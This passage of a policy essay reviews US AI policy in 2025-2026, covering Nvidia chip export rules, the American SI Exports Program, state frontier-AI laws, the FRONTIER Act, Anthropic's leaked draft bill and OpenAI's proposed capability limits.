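In May 2025, days after Smith's testimony, BIS announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, which it had never enforced. The decision removed the caps Smith opposed, but also the standards he had wanted to keep and the tier system that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted to tighten or redraw.

The H20 restrictions Anthropic requested lasted about three months. According to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, the Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put this into effect in January 2026 by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case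 review.

The government takes 25% of Nvidia's H200 sales to China, so it earns money from exports that it also has to review for security risks. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve the exports faster.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the third quarter of 2026. It then stopped shipping them despite having US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, ABC News reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

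### Tighter rules and a sales campaign

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules and named the companies it would help to export American AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Exporters now need a license to supply foreign data centers that provide significant computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, also formally repealed the diffusion rule.

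Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cited reports that Nvidia had $12 billion in chip deals with a company called Megaspeed and that some of the chips may have gone to China. If the reports are right, they support Anthropic's concern about smuggling. Renting is a different problem because the chips never have to cross a border, and none of the measures Anthropic listed in March 2025 directly addressed it.

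The rule also includes something close to what Smith wanted. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without the new country license if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

The export campaign began with the AI Action Plan, which recommended that the Commerce Department collect "full-stack" packages, from chips to applications, for sale to allies. The plan also recommended location checks on chips to catch diversion. Trump ordered the sales program in July 2025. It is now officially called the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Commerce chose 33 consortia, and Microsoft leads at least one of them, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American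 CEOs* (2026). American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers, and the chosen consortia get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The financing goes beyond the quick, reliable supply that Smith had asked for.

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned in June that the program could approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. That risk grew on 30 November, when Commerce was due to start accepting single-deal applications from companies that do not offer the full range of technology.

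## Rules at home: state laws, safety testing and copyright

The export rules mostly affected chip sellers and foreign buyers, but domestic rules on AI models would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and the startups that a16z finances. So each business had to decide how much government direction it would accept for itself.

### Regulating use or development

a16z's case against regulating AI models starts with the behavior of large companies. In their 2024 manifesto, Andreessen and Horowitz argued that dominant companies begin as startups and then try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them". They do this through regulatory capture, which means shaping laws so that the laws protect them from new competitors. The founders blamed it for monopolies, slow productivity growth and the rising price of housing, health care and education.

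In its reply to OSTP, the firm added that compliance costs weigh most on startups without lawyers. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the law should punish people who use AI to do harm, and should not regulate how models are made. They pointed out that the law forbids using a computer to hurt somebody but doesn't dictate how to build one. Under their proposal, officials would enforce existing laws on fraud, consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust, and lawmakers would fill any gaps. The federal government would regulate the national market for models, and states would police harmful conduct within their borders.

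The computer is a convenient example, but American law does regulate how companies design aircraft and test drugs, because punishing the maker afterwards comes too late for the victims. Whether AI models are more like computers or aircraft depends on how much damage a single misuse could do. a16z dismissed rules aimed at the worst cases as the product of "speculative fear". The argument about cost is also weaker when a law exempts small companies. New York's frontier AI law, for instance, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

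Andreessen and Horowitz of a16z also wanted the government to play a role in the economy. They asked for policies to rebuild American manufacturing around automation and AI, environmental reform to encourage nuclear power, and more skilled immigration. They also wanted new companies to rebuild the defense industry, and "a whole-of-government program" to help US technology companies succeed abroad. They didn't estimate what any of this would cost. The program to help companies abroad would benefit Microsoft at least as much as a startup, since few startups have much to export.

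Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, argued in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) that a16z wants light rules for crypto and AI because it owns stakes in companies in both industries, and wants government contracts because those companies would win them. He noted that the firm had put nearly $50 million into political committees, most of it into Fairshake, the crypto industry's main one.

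Andreessen and Horowitz had written in the manifesto that their political work was "entirely focused on defending Little Tech", and that competition from startups benefits customers and forces incumbents to improve. Both accounts can be true. Karpf's account explains why the firm chose these causes, but a rule that keeps startups out of a market would hurt customers even if it also lost a16z money.

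### Voluntary tests, binding protection

OpenAI's January 2025 Blueprint proposed a voluntary program in which developers would help the government design tests, submit their models and share information. In return, federal law would preempt, or override, state laws on the kinds of risk that the national security agencies handled.

Under the detailed plan Lehane gave in March, the Commerce Department would run a single "front door" for AI companies, perhaps by remaking the AI Safety Institute, a small office that tested models by agreement with their developers. Participating companies would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. To justify this, Lehane counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. Most bills never become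 law, and the one Lehane named, California's SB 1047, was a 2024 bill that the governor had vetoed. Lehane conceded in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so OSTP could not have granted it.

The trade is uneven because the protection would bind the states without binding the companies to anything. If a company submitted a new model and federal testers found that it gave real help to someone making a pathogen, Lehane's proposal would not require the company to fix the model, delay its release or publish the result, and states could not require those steps either.

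The threat of state law would give companies a reason to cooperate if they lost their protection by ignoring the testers or leaving the program. Lehane proposed preemption for "participating companies" but did not specify what would end their participation. In the same passage, he asked for a guarantee that state laws would not undermine the country's lead in AI. Such a guarantee could protect even companies that never joined.

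Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, had complained about the terms in January. According to its *Star-Spangled AI*, OpenAI "broadly concedes very little" and asked for total preemption of state safety rules in exchange. The request was limited to national security risks, so "total" overstates it. But ARI welcomed the proposal that government and developers share information about threats.

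### When testing becomes a duty

Anthropic wanted the government to learn how to test models before deciding what to require. In March 2025 it asked OSTP to keep the AI Safety Institute, give federal testers access to classified computing, and hire people who understood both AI and national security. It said that if evidence then showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them.

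Anthropic did not suggest who would judge the evidence or how much would be enough. Its own tests had already provided some evidence, finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, was getting better at helping with parts of biological weapons development.

Anthropic's submission did not ask for preemption of state laws or protection from copyright claims, although the company would have gained from both. Authors and music publishers were suing it over its training data at the time. The omissions do not prove that Anthropic opposed either measure, but unlike OpenAI, it did not make its offer of testing conditional on relief from other rules.

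Some readers who worried about AI safety were still disappointed. One commented on a copy of Anthropic's summary on the forum LessWrong, objecting that the company had covered deliberate misuse and competition with China but not accidents. If AI were a car, the commenter wrote, it would need seatbelts and perhaps a speed limit, so developers should change what they build and not only test it afterwards. The criticism is largely right about the submission itself. Anthropic came closest to addressing accidents when it asked the government to study what security might be necessary to keep control of highly autonomous models, but it proposed no limit on what a developer could train.

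### Copyright and the "freedom to learn"

Developers copy books, articles and images to train models. American law allows some copying without permission, known as fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Lehane argued that training qualifies as fair use because models extract patterns from works to make something new, without reducing the works' commercial value.

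OpenAI wanted the government to monitor copyright lawsuits and intervene where it saw a threat to innovation. It also wanted the government to keep "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American companies. a16z asked the administration to clarify that existing copyright law protects AI training. The White House can express that opinion, but only courts can give a binding interpretation of the Copyright Act, and only Congress can change it.

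Lehane warned that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and Americans lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". That assumes American developers would lose access to the data. They could still license works, use those in the public domain and leave out works whose owners refused. This would cost money and might weaken their models, but OpenAI was already paying publishers such as the Associated Press and News Corp for content.

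More than 400 actors, directors, musicians and other artists made a similar point in an open letter to the White House that March. They objected that wealthy technology companies, which could negotiate licenses as other industries do, wanted special permission to use creative work for free. Artists also have reason to dispute Lehane's claim about commercial value, because a model trained on thousands of novels can produce cheap novels that compete with them.

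Federal judges disagreed in 2025 about whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Two days after Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Earlier that year, Judge Stephanos Bibas had rejected the fair use defense of Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Trial rulings do not bind other judges, so these left the general question to the appeals courts and Congress.

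The AI Action Plan did not address copyright in training data. On the day of its release, Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for everything their models learn from.

### The states legislate

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, which was more preemption than OpenAI had requested. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. Anthropic had opposed it as "too blunt an instrument". The company preferred a single national standard requiring developers to report on their safety testing, but wanted states to remain free to act if the federal government did not.

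The Action Plan came closer to OpenAI's position on testing. It recommended that the AI Safety Institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, but it did not recommend making the tests compulsory. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary money for AI, so states could keep their rules but might lose funding. But the plan also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

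Republicans tried again in November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but failed. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Without a new statute, the task force has to show that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, the difficulty Lehane had anticipated in the footnote.

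Three states went ahead with laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which will start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws require companies to do some of what OpenAI had offered to do voluntarily, without giving them protection in return.

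### Congress looks for a trade of its own

Around the start of June 2026, Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. This gave OpenAI something like the testing program it had asked for, but not the preemption of state laws. Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on model development for three years.

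In return for this protection, developers would have had to accept stricter terms than OpenAI had offered. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described mandatory safety frameworks, audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day. ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum in state law into a federal maximum.

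In July the sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. It won over several of the draft's critics. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill's duties vary with the size of the developer, which answers part of a16z's complaint about small companies.

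But the new preemption had no end date and would start at once, while the market of independent auditors would take years to set up. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warned of a serious gap in oversight during those years. As with OpenAI's trade, states would lose their powers before anything had replaced them. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the audits begin. ARI also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, so employees in California could end up with less protection than they have now.

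Senators were negotiating a separate bill that would legally require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

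On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic now requested preemption, which it had not done in 2025. The bill would also require independent evaluators to assess frontier developers whether or not the government had found evidence of critical risk, a firmer obligation than Anthropic had proposed in 2025.

The draft set a high bar for stopping a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could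 suspend a model.

| | FRONTIER Act | Senate talks | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Licensed independent auditors | Undecided | Evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| How the government stops one | It can halt deployment | It blocks the release, and the company can sue | It asks a federal court for an order |
| State laws | Overrides those on catastrophic risk | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides those on frontier AI, but not child safety or civil rights laws |

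The developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bullock, who had praised the FRONTIER Act, expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, added that the court would decide "without deference" to either Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

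A role for the courts is reasonable, because an official could block a company's models simply because the administration dislikes the company. Hashim thought Anthropic had this risk in mind after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. The Senate negotiators also gave companies access to a judge, but under their plan the model would normally stay off the market while the company sued. Under Anthropic's plan, the model would stay available while the government gathered its evidence, which is strange because the government must already have shown that the danger is imminent.

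Hashim found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research. But the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another act to tighten the rules. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own forecasts of very rapid progress.

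Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that policymakers had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. He called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a company circulates what it is asking for rather than its ideal law, but thought it a bad sign that Anthropic would offer these terms as a starting point.

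### OpenAI proposes a limit

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal resembles the speed limit that the LessWrong commenter wanted from Anthropic, and goes well beyond the optional testing OpenAI offered in 2025.

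OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied within days that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan expected it to lead labs to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan still published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate on the problem.

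Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement among labs. A lab that expected to win by breaking it would need a reason to comply, which legislation could provide. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also violate antitrust law, so even a private agreement could need the federal government's permission.
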